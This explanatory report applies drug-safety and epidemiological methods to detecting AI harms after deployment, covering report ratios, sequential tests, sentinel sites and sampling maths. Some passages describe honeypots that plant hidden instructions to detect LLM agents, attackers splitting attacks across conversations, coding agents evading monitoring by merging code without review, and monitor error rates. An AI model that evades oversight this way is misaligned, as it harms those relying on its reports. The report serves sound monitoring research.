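| | Reports about self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| All other models | 30 | 3,000 | 1% |

PRR = (12 / 200) / (30 / 3,000) = 6

If the model had the same mix of reports as the others, the regulator would expect two reports about self-harm instead of 12. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of actual to expected reports runs from about 3.1 to 11.5, well above 1. A common rule in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a simple test of statistical significance, and this example easily meets all three criteria.

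The method works well even when models differ in popularity. A model with ten times as many users should receive roughly ten times as many reports of every kind, so the shares stay the same. General reluctance to report cancels out in the same way. However, a ratio of 6 does not mean the model is six times as dangerous, because the regulator doesn't know how many people used it without a problem.

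Publicity can produce the same figure. Suppose the model is no worse than the others and has 190 reports, of which two, or about 1%, are about self-harm, as for the other models. Then a newspaper publishes a story about a suicide involving this model, which prompts ten people to report similar experiences that they would otherwise not have reported. The regulator now has 12 reports about self-harm out of 200, which gives a ratio of 6.

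All ten of those reports may be true, but users of other models had no such prompt to report, so the comparison is no longer fair. The regulator could check when the events happened as well as when the reports arrived. If most of the ten arrived within a week of the story but described events from the previous two years, publicity probably prompted them. The regulator could also recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the story.

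The ratio can also be low when there is a real problem. If a billing fault led to 1,000 extra complaints about the same model, only 12 of its 1,200 reports would concern self-harm, and the ratio would drop to 1. The ratio would also be 1 if every model encouraged self-harm equally often. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low one is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### How a vaccine signal became a finding

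In 2021, doctors noticed that some patients developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, soon after a COVID-19 vaccination. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a passive system in the United States, was also receiving reports of such cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how later analysis of those reports showed that the problem was concentrated in younger men, and argues that analysts could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

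Researchers could not tell from the reports how much the vaccines raised the risk, because doctors who had heard about the problem were more likely to look for it in vaccinated patients (the publicity effect again). To measure the risk, researchers needed data that did not depend on anyone deciding to report.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects vaccination records with the medical records of several American healthcare organisations. In *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination*, Nicola Klein and colleagues (2021) checked these records every week, covering about 6.2 million vaccinated people. They compared people who had recently had a dose with similar people whose dose was at least three weeks earlier. With all ages combined, they found no signal for myocarditis. But among people aged 12 to 39, myocarditis was roughly ten times as common in the first week after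 a dose as it was three or more weeks after, or about six extra cases per million doses.

Checking every week raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once has about a 32% chance of producing at least one if researchers repeat it 50 times as data accumulate. Klein and colleagues therefore treated a result as a signal only if its p-value was below 0.0048, instead of the usual 0.05. This kept the overall chance of a false alarm for each outcome below 5% over two years of weekly checks.

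A sequential test builds this protection into the method. In a simple version, researchers ask how much better a doubled rate explains the data than the normal rate does. If they expected E cases by now and have seen n, the likelihood ratio is:

2^n × e^(−E)

They raise an alarm if this ratio ever reaches 20. Suppose they expected three cases. Eight cases give a ratio of about 13, so they keep watching. A ninth brings it to about 25, and they raise the alarm. If the rate is normal, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often they check.

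Researchers don't know beforehand whether a vaccine would double a risk or multiply it by ten. A widely used version called MaxSPRT compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best, and sets a stricter threshold to compensate. The ratio can be unstable at first. If researchers expect only 0.01 cases in the first few days and one patient falls ill, it is already about 37. One remedy, discussed in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015), is to wait for a minimum number of cases before raising an alarm.

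Sequential tests limit false alarms due to chance, but they don't protect against bias. If doctors test vaccinated patients more often, more data will only make the wrong answer look more certain. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) therefore combines MaxSPRT with a correction for bias. One way to estimate the bias is to run the same comparison on conditions that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as ingrown toenails. If those also seem to increase after vaccination, the comparison is flawed.

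The main obstacle to using this kind of test for AI is estimating the expected number of cases, E. Researchers can calculate E for vaccines from medical records. To calculate it for an AI agent, they would need to know how much people use the agent and how often similar systems cause harm, and outsiders usually know neither.

### Collecting reports from AI users

Dai and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI similar to VAERS. People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences, an organisation would combine the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action. The AIID and the OECD monitor don't do this, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems.

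The closest example so far came about by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained on social media that it had become absurdly flattering. Some posted examples in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Social media worked as a reporting system because the fault affected almost everyone and the examples were funny or shocking. Wrong advice to a few hundred kidney patients would be much less likely to go viral.

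How reports are used matters as much as how many come in. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints on to the banks, which have to respond. This may help individual customers, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to enforcement or new laws. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for unusual numbers of reports about the same vaccine and reaction. Researchers in one hospital system have started to do something similar with doctors' feedback on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. They grouped the comments by topic and found types of error that could affect patients' safety, such as mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule.

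User reports can also reveal discrimination, even if nobody knows how many people were harmed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. If people with surnames from a particular minority make up 10% of the job applicants who use the hiring tool but send in 17.5% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

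They may be readier to complain, so the method sets a limit on how much readier they could be. If this group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as the average applicant, its members suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. If the limit were 1.75, the result would be 1, and the complaints would not be evidence of discrimination. The conclusion therefore depends on the limit, which can't be worked out from the reports.

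The researchers use a sequential test to check each group as reports arrive, with a correction for testing many groups at once. They tried it on real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that originally revealed the problem. This is encouraging, but they already knew which groups to expect, and a new AI system would be a harder test.

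This approach could even work for the hiring tool if the system accepted complaints about any hiring decision, because applicants would not need to know that software was involved. Someone would still have to find out which firms used the tool and who had applied to them, which might require forcing the firms to disclose it.

A developer running the reporting system could act on reports quickly, but could also ignore or hide embarrassing patterns. An independent charity would not have this conflict of interest, but it would know less about the AI and could run out of money. Campaigners or competitors could also flood the system with false reports. A sequential test would count the false reports as genuine, so the organisation would need to check a random sample of reports, for instance by asking for the conversations in question.

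User reports are much less useful for agents that work unattended inside firms. If an agent enters false figures in a company's accounts, there may be no user to report it, and someone will have to check the accounts to find the error.

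## How would sentinel sites detect AI incidents?

Few firms will search an AI agent's work for hidden errors without a reason. In a sentinel network, chosen sites would search on a schedule and report every time, even when they find no errors. Health agencies have run such networks for decades, and people building one for AI could easily repeat some of their mistakes.

### How an influenza network runs

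In England, a network of general practices reports every week how many patients have had an influenza-like illness. To set up such a network, a health agency picks practices in different regions, in both towns and villages, so that one local outbreak does not dominate the figures. Each practice has a list of registered patients, so the agency knows how many people the network covers. All the practices use the same case definition. The equivalent American network defines a case as a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat.

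Suppose 100 practices with 800,000 registered patients report about 40 cases in a typical summer week, which gives a baseline of 5 per 100,000 patients. If the weekly rate outside the influenza season has a standard deviation of 1.5, the agency might set its alarm threshold two standard deviations above the baseline, at 8 per 100,000.

One week in October, 80 of 100 practices report a total of 60 cases and the other 20 send no report. The agency divides the 60 cases by the 640,000 patients of the practices that reported, gets a rate of 9.4 per 100,000, and raises the alarm. If it had counted the missing reports as zeros, the rate would have been 7.5 and it would not have raised the alarm.

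The alarm starts an investigation. Many infections cause fever and a cough, so practices take swabs from some patients and a laboratory tests them for influenza. If the swabs are negative, the agency looks for another virus, or for a mundane explanation such as a practice that has started counting ordinary colds.

The network misses people who stay at home when they are ill. Some countries fill this gap with volunteers, such as Canada's FluWatchers, who regularly answer surveys about their symptoms. But Rilkoff, Struck and colleagues (2024) note in *Innovations in public health surveillance* that men, the youngest and oldest age groups, and people with less income or education are less likely to take part.

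### What antenatal clinics got wrong about HIV

From the late 1980s, many countries tracked HIV through antenatal clinics. The clinics already took blood from pregnant women to test for syphilis, so health workers could remove the names and test the leftover blood for HIV. This avoided the bias that arises when people refuse a test, but it meant nobody could tell an infected woman her result.

Pregnant women are not typical of the population. Nearly all have recently had unprotected sex, so pregnant teenagers are more likely to have HIV than teenagers in general. HIV also reduces fertility, so older women with the virus are less likely to attend an antenatal clinic. The tests provided no direct information about men. Many of the clinics were also in or near towns, where HIV was often more common.

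In 2007, health officials cut their estimate of how many people in India had HIV from 5.7 million to about 2.5 million, after a national household survey and a larger sentinel network gave them better data. The old estimate had relied heavily on data from large public hospitals, where private hospitals often sent their patients with HIV.

Clinics like these could still show trends. If the same clinics test the same kinds of women every year and the share with HIV rises from 4% to 8%, the epidemic has probably grown, even if neither figure is right for the whole country. Similarly, reports from a fixed group of unusually careful firms might show that AI incidents were becoming more common while understating how common they were.

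### Diseases that reveal their cause

In 1976, the physician David Rutstein and his colleagues published a list of "sentinel health events", which were preventable illnesses, disabilities and deaths that should prompt doctors to ask what had gone wrong. One example was a death from diphtheria, which a vaccine prevents. In 1983, Rutstein and others published a list for the workplace that matched 50 conditions to the jobs and substances likely to cause them. A doctor who diagnoses silicosis knows that the patient has breathed in silica dust, even if the doctor has never seen the patient's workplace.

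In 1974, before the workplace list existed, a chemical company reported that three workers at its plastics factory in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. This cancer is so rare that three cases at one factory could hardly be a coincidence. Investigators identified the cause as vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic.

In 1987, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health used Rutstein's idea to build the Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risks (SENSOR). Doctors report selected conditions, such as silicosis and work-related asthma, to their state's health department. Staff there confirm the diagnosis and find out where the patient worked. They may then inspect the workplace and check the patient's colleagues, so one report can uncover several cases, some in people who didn't know they were ill.

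Few AI harms are as distinctive as silicosis. The closest is probably a court filing that cites nonexistent cases, which lawyers seldom produced before chatbots. A court clerk can spot one without knowing what software the lawyer used, and investigators could then check the firm's other filings. By contrast, a rejected job application looks the same whether a person or a program rejected it.

Some rare poisonings might also help sentinel sites detect AI incidents. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT, began a health experiment, and developed hallucinations and paranoia from bromide poisoning. Bromide poisoning is now so unusual that doctors will want to know how it happened, and the chatbot may come up when they ask. They are much less likely to ask about a chatbot when a patient has taken too much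 paracetamol.

### Searching psychiatric records

The largest attempts to find AI harm in this way have used psychiatric records. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of all 53,974 people who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* presents their study.

These records contained 10.7 million clinical notes. The researchers searched them for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variations and misspellings that they had asked ChatGPT to list. Only 181 notes matched, from 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with a harmful effect on mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Six patients had suicidal thoughts or had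 harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for companionship or to talk through their problems.

The true number of harmed patients could be higher or lower than 38. It could be higher because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "an AI girlfriend". It could be lower because some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but the study did not measure how many cases it missed. He also said that part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots probably reflected greater awareness among staff.

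The researchers wrote that the notes were by no means evidence of a causal effect, but the OECD's automated incident monitor classifies the study as an event in which chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health and suicides (OECD, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, 2026).

In a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Zachary Bergson and colleagues looked for AI keywords in the records of patients with psychosis, and three raters read the notes. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes the search, and Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports the results published in October.

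| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in psychiatric or mental health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| What counted as a case | Any potentially harmful effect on mental health | Psychosis linked with chatbot use |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The Danish rate is more than five times Vanderbilt's, but most of the difference probably comes from the case definitions. If only the 11 Danish patients with delusions are counted, the Danish rate falls to 2.0 per 10,000, fairly close to Vanderbilt's.

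The Vanderbilt raters found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Someone who believes that an AI is controlling the government may never have talked to one. A keyword search without human readers would have mixed these patients with those who had recorded chatbot use.

In 64% of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot had worsened symptoms that the patient already had, and it rarely seemed to have triggered new ones. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. This timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible, because about 57% of the study period fell after the release, and a constant rate would have produced about 16 cases in that time. More people were also using chatbots by then, and psychiatrists had begun to hear about the problem.

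John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected to see many patients with "AI psychosis" after reading about it in the news, but they never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience is consistent with the Vanderbilt figures. At 1.3 cases per 10,000 patients, a clinic with 1,000 patients would see about 0.13 cases on average in more than three years. His experience is therefore evidence against a large increase in cases, but it can't rule out a rare effect.

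Psychiatrists may also miss cases because patients do not tell them enough. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reports that some patients mention a chatbot but not what they have told it. If three-quarters of the relevant chatbot use never reached the notes, the true rate at Vanderbilt would be about 5 per 10,000.

### Asking every patient

A sentinel clinic would do better to ask every patient the same questions than to search what staff happened to record. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) used part of this design in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, collecting data on chatbot use from consecutive patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital over six months. Consecutive sampling prevents researchers from picking only the striking cases and provides a denominator.

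*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* suggests recording how long patients use AI, what for, and whether it has changed their beliefs or decisions about treatment, because a note saying "uses ChatGPT" is of little clinical use. Some patients might also share their conversations. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

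Establishing the cause of an incident is hard even with a full chat log. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes a patient whose psychosis followed drug use. The psychiatrists considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, but not the main cause. On the WHO-UMC causality scale, the link between the chatbot and the psychosis would probably rate no higher than "possible".

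A clinic that asked all its patients about chatbot use could at least compare those whose delusions had worsened with its other patients. Suppose 30% of the patients with worsening delusions had been talking to a chatbot for hours a day. If only 5% of the others had done the same, the clinic would have a signal worth investigating, but if the figure was also 30%, it would not. Even a large difference might arise partly because some people who are becoming ill turn to chatbots when they can't sleep.

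### Other places where harm might surface

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) quotes Binghamton University researchers as saying that when AI health guidance causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". This slightly overstates the problem, because the harm itself often leaves a record. The article is about David Rosenthal, who alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT advised him on drug doses and supported his decision not to take a mood stabiliser. He spent several weeks in hospital in 2025. The hospital would have a record of his stay, but a search could link it to ChatGPT only if someone had mentioned ChatGPT in the record.

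Other organisations also see harm without seeing the AI system behind it. They could become sentinel sites by adding a question to work they already do:

| Site | Known population | Question to add |
|---|---|---|
| Poison centre | Everyone in the region it serves | Did the caller take the substance on a chatbot's advice? |
| Coroner | All deaths referred from one district | Do the person's devices contain relevant conversations? |
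| Bank's fraud desk | The bank's customers | Is there evidence of a cloned voice or an AI agent? |
| Security response team | The organisations it protects | Do the logs show signs of an agent? |

If coroners checked devices after every suicide, detection would not depend on families searching the phone, as Adam Raine's parents did. Some phones would stay locked, and coroners should report those deaths separately instead of counting them as deaths without AI involvement. The checks would also expose very private conversations, so they would need clear legal limits.

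AI incidents would be harder for the fraud desk to identify. If a customer sends money to a caller who sounds like her son, she usually can't tell whether the voice was synthetic, and without a recording the bank can't either. Most of the cases the desk counted would therefore be suspected, not confirmed.

These sites can find only the harms they ask about. To find new kinds of harm, they could search for unexpected clusters in what people report. Rilkoff and colleagues describe a program that grouped free-text complaints from New York City emergency departments without a case definition. On past data, it found more events of interest than the city's existing methods, with fewer false alarms. A similar program might detect that five callers to a poison centre had all mixed the same two cleaning products, and staff could then ask the callers where they got the idea.

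### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a computer that exists only to attract attackers. It has no legitimate users, so any attempt to log in is suspicious. The hard part is distinguishing AI agents from the simple programs that constantly scan the internet for weak passwords.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used two tests to identify AI agents among intruders. They set up decoys at 10 internet addresses in various countries and hid instructions in places an intruder would read, such as the login message. A simple program ignores these instructions, but a language model may follow them. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured how quickly intruders replied. In their own trials, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds. Most simple programs were as fast as the agents, so an intruder was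 likely to be an AI agent only if it both followed the instructions and replied quickly.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight might have come from AI agents. At least one of the eight probably came from a person, because the intruder often took more than ten seconds between commands. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, including 14 by potential agents, three of which had passed both tests.

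The share of attackers who use AI could be higher than three in 16.6 million, because that figure counts interactions. A simple program can try thousands of passwords, and one address accounted for 156,368 interactions, while an agent might need only one visit. The 14 potential cases came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer attackers than cases.

The decoys probably also missed some agents. An agent fails the first test if it ignores hidden instructions, which developers increasingly train their models to do. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that they watched only a small part of the internet and that attackers with valuable targets may behave differently. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for data on medicines, so it would have had no reason to visit a random server.

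A newer design works even if the agent ignores hidden instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that appear to hold valuable passwords. To get the passwords, the agent has to complete seemingly routine steps, such as naming its model and writing a short explanation of each request. Models have different writing habits, so the researchers can compare the text with samples from known models. They can also delay a reply to see how long the agent's software waits.

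With 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names no longer helped identify the model, but the writing still did. These were laboratory tests in which every attacker was an AI agent running one of the 15 models. On the open internet, a decoy would also attract people, simple programs and unfamiliar models. Pasquini and colleagues also cite a test in which an agent recognised 97% of decoys when told what clues to look for, compared with 19% when it wasn't told.

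Such a decoy might have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it but didn't know whose agent it was. Identifying the model would have suggested which developer to contact, but the developer of a widely used model would still have to work out which customer was responsible.

Other decoys imitate AI systems. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes decoys that look like model servers left open to the internet, and notes that academic research on such decoys is only beginning. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on a similar network of decoys, though Zenity sells security products and so has an interest in finding attacks. It also reports that attackers take over other people's AI servers and use them to run agents against third parties. In such cases, even the server's owner does not know about the deployment.

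Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing mainly for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat from AI agents that carry out attacks. They recommend that organisations which already run decoys start recording agent activity. This would cost little and could produce useful trend data if the operators agreed on a case definition. The data would reveal little about agents that cause harm while doing ordinary office work.

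### Firms that check their own agents

Firms, hospitals and public agencies could act as sentinel sites for the AI systems they use. A regulator would choose them at random from a register and invite or require them to take part. Each site would record its exposure, such as the number of tasks its agents complete in a month. Staff would then compare the agents' logs with a list of the systems the agents are allowed to enter. They would report any unauthorised access or near miss, using the three grades of the worked definition. If they found none, they would report zero.

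At the haulage firm, someone would list every outside system the accounts agent had logged in to that month. The supplier's billing system would stand out, even though nobody had noticed the 3 a.m. login at the time.

The firm could also plant a false password in an old email. The password would open nothing, but any attempt to use it would send an alert. No employee has a reason to try it, so an alert would probably mean that an agent, or a thief, had searched for passwords. This would reveal near misses that otherwise look like ordinary failed logins.

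Other harms need different checks. A hospital could compare 50 AI-written notes a month with recordings of the appointments. Once it knew its usual number of errors, it could set an alarm threshold, as influenza networks do. An employer could give its hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's surname. This would detect the bias that neither the applicants nor the firms had noticed.

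A single confirmed case of unauthorised access should trigger an investigation. The investigators would look beyond the site that reported it, as in the SENSOR programme. They would ask the supplier which other customers ran the same model version with similar permissions, and tell those customers what to look for.

### Volunteers, fatigue and the effect of being watched

Firms that volunteer are likely to be more careful than average, because firms with chaotic records are reluctant to show them to a regulator. Some may volunteer because they have already had an incident, which would bias the results the other way. A regulator can reduce the problem by inviting firms at random and recording who refuses. If most refusals come from small firms, for example, it can recruit more small firms. But it can't correct for differences it doesn't know about, so compulsory participation would be better,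 provided sites could report incidents without being punished for them.

Sites also get tired of reporting, especially when they report zero month after month. A site that has stopped looking may go on sending zeros, which is worse than sending nothing because the regulator can't tell those zeros from real ones. One remedy is to plant fake incidents in some sites' logs. If the sites find 80 out of 100, the network's sensitivity is about 80%. Automating part of the check would also help. If 500 sites each spent two hours a week on the check, the total would be about 50,000 hours a year, or roughly 30 full-time jobs.

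A firm that knows somebody will read its agents' logs may restrict what the agents can do. That benefits the firm and its suppliers, but it makes the site less typical of firms outside the network. The regulator could estimate this effect by comparing logs from before and after the firm joined, if the earlier logs still exist. A lower incident rate after joining would suggest that the firm had changed its behaviour, although changes in the AI model could also explain it.

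### What 500 firms would catch

In the earlier example, 10,000 firms ran the same agent and ten of them had a serious incident in one year. If 500 randomly chosen firms were sentinel sites, each incident would have a 5% chance of happening at one of them. The chance that the network catches at least one depends on how well the sites look and who joins:

| Sites | Chance of catching at least one of ten incidents |
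|---|---|
| 500 random firms that find every incident | 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40% |
| 500 random firms that find 80% of incidents | 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34% |
| 500 volunteers with half the average risk that find every incident | 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22% |

Fatigue would lower these figures further. If only 300 of the 500 randomly chosen firms were still looking, the chance of detection would fall from 40% to about 26%, even if those firms found every incident they had.

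These chances are lower than the passive system's 46% chance of producing at least one report in the original example. Combining the two systems, with 500 random sites at 80% sensitivity and the other 9,500 firms reporting as before, raises the chance of hearing about at least one incident to about 64%. The regulator would need about 2,600 sites with perfect detection to reach 95% through the network alone.

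The network would also be poor at estimating the number of rare incidents. If it found one, the best estimate for all 10,000 firms would be 20, but the true number could plausibly be from one to more than 100. Finding none in a year would be weak evidence that there had been few, since that would happen about 5% of the time even if there were 60 incidents.

The network would do much better at detecting faults that many firms share. If 40 of the 10,000 firms used the biased hiring tool, a random network of 500 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. One good test at that firm could expose the problem at all 40, because the supplier knows which firms use the tool. Similarly, suppose a faulty update made agents enter forbidden systems at 100 firms in the same week. Even if the network detected only 80% of incidents at its member firms, it would have about a 91% chance of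 finding two or more cases that week. If all 10,000 firms together usually had ten such incidents a year, two in one week would be a clear warning.

A network of 500 sites could also track fairly common harms. If 400 of the 10,000 firms had an incident each year, the network would find about 20 cases on average, assuming its sites detected every incident. A doubling to 40 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But if serious incidents across all the firms fell from ten a year to five, the network would average one case every four years instead of one every two, and the regulator might be unable to detect the improvement even after a decade.

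## How many records must be sampled to find a rare harm?

A firm that acts as a sentinel site may have a million agent sessions in its logs, too many for its staff to read. They can read a random sample, but a small one will usually miss a rare harm. The number of records they need depends mainly on how common the harm is and how reliably reviewers recognise it.

### The chance of finding at least one case

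Suppose a share p of all records contains a harm, and a reviewer who reads such a record recognises the harm with probability s, the sensitivity of the review. A randomly chosen record then yields a case with probability ps and no case with probability 1 − ps. If the records are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all yield nothing is (1 − ps)^n. So:

P(at least one case found) = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

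For 95% certainty, (1 − ps)^n must fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps). The numerator is about −3 and, when ps is small, the denominator is about −ps, so n is roughly 3 / ps.

| Harm occurs in | Records to read if reviewers miss nothing | Records to read if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 record in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million |

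The number of records to sample barely depends on the size of the archive. A random sample of 30,000 works about as well for a billion records as for a million, just as a pollster doesn't need to survey more people in a large country than in a small one.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of harm when reviewers read n records and find none. The usual 95% limit is the rate p at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers detect a harm with probability s < 1, the limit rises to about 3/(ns).

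For example, the haulage firm might check 500 random sessions of its accounts agent and find no unauthorised access. The true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. If the agent runs 20,000 sessions a year, up to 120 of them could involve unauthorised access.

Companies use samples of roughly this size. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a company that ran the same customer traffic through an old assistant and its replacement. Reviewers compared 2,795 exchanges from the old assistant with 2,318 responses from the new one, looking for risks such as false promises and mishandled refunds. They found no statistically reliable increase. Even if they had found no cases of a given problem in the 2,318 responses, its true rate could have been as high as 1 in 770. The paper rightly treats its result as monitoring evidence, not proof that the two assistants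 are equally safe.

Measuring a rate takes far more records than finding a single case. If reviewers find one case in 30,000 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400, a range almost useless for setting policy. To get within about 20% of the true rate, they need around 100 cases, which takes about a million records if the rate is 1 in 10,000. A regulator that wants an 80% chance of noticing that a new model version has doubled this rate needs about 230,000 records from each of the old and new versions.

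### Why real samples do worse

The formula assumes that each record is an independent draw, but harms tend to cluster in a few users or firms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and all the harmful ones come from one in every 1,000 users, a tenth of whose conversations are harmful. If reviewers read one conversation from each of 30,000 users, they still have a 95% chance of finding a case. If they read 100 conversations from each of 300 users, they will probably find nothing, because there is only a 26% chance that the 300 include an affected user.

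Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records from each user and ρ is how alike one user's records are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all the same). In this example ρ is about 0.1, so the design effect is about 10.9, and the 30,000 conversations contain about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

Clustering is common in practice. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 real sessions for misconduct by coding agents. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, the agent seriously evaded monitoring, for instance by merging code without the required review. One user accounted for almost half of these cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Excluding that user would cut the rate by nearly half, unless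 they also supplied a large share of the sessions.

A study that ignores clustering will report too narrow a margin of error. *DelusionEval* (2026), which examines how chatbots respond to delusional users, avoids this by resampling first the participants and then each participant's conversations. The resulting intervals are wide. In one comparison of how often two models facilitated harm, with only eight participants, the estimated difference was 6.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 15.2.

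A simple remedy is to sample one conversation per user. Anthropic did something similar in a study of people who ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, then filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations.

But this remedy makes it harder to detect harms that only become visible across several conversations. The state-linked hackers who used Claude in 2025 split their attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Suppose an attacker spreads an attack over five conversations from one account, and a reviewer has to see at least three of them to recognise it. If reviewers sample 1% of all conversations at random, their chance of seeing at least three of the five is about 1 in 100,000. If they instead sample 1% of accounts and read every conversation in them, the chance is 1 in 100, for about the same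 amount of reading. A regulator therefore needs both kinds of sample, one with many users and one with complete histories.

The damage may also happen outside the record. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs in 0.048% of them that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a false premise. They consider this a lower bound, because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never return to the chat to say so. Agents' logs have the same weakness. Transluce's reviewers often couldn't judge how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the user's code. These problems lower s in the formula, and sampling more records can't reveal a harm that leaves no trace in any of them.

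### Why most flags are false

A classifier can read a million records in a few hours, so a company could check every record instead of a sample, but when serious harms are rare, most of the records it flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of the million records contain a serious harm, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It would flag 90 of the 100 harmful records and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 0.9% of the 10,089 flagged records would contain a serious harm.

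Some monitors are much less specific than this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, raised false alarms on 32% of harmless examples when given direct instructions and on 50% when asked to cite evidence. At 32%, it would wrongly flag about 320,000 of the million records. Benchmark examples may be harder to judge than everyday traffic, though, and newer models probably do better.

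OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents suggests that a much lower false alarm rate is possible. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. Even with only 20 million sessions, that is about one moderate alert per 20,000. The low number doesn't establish that the monitor catches most misconduct, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also raise few alerts. OpenAI's monitor did flag every case that employees had reported, which is reassuring, but employees mostly report the cases that are easiest to notice.

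### Two-stage review

The usual solution is to follow a fast, broad screen with a slower, more careful check. Suppose a stronger model or a trained person examines the 10,089 flagged records with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. This second check would flag about 86 of the 90 real cases, along with about 100 false alarms. An investigator would then have about 186 records to review, nearly half of them real cases.

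This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a burglary scene, both models might wrongly flag the request for the same reason, and the second stage would then remove fewer false alarms than expected. The second stage also can't recover a case that the first one missed. In the example, 14 of the 100 harms go undetected.

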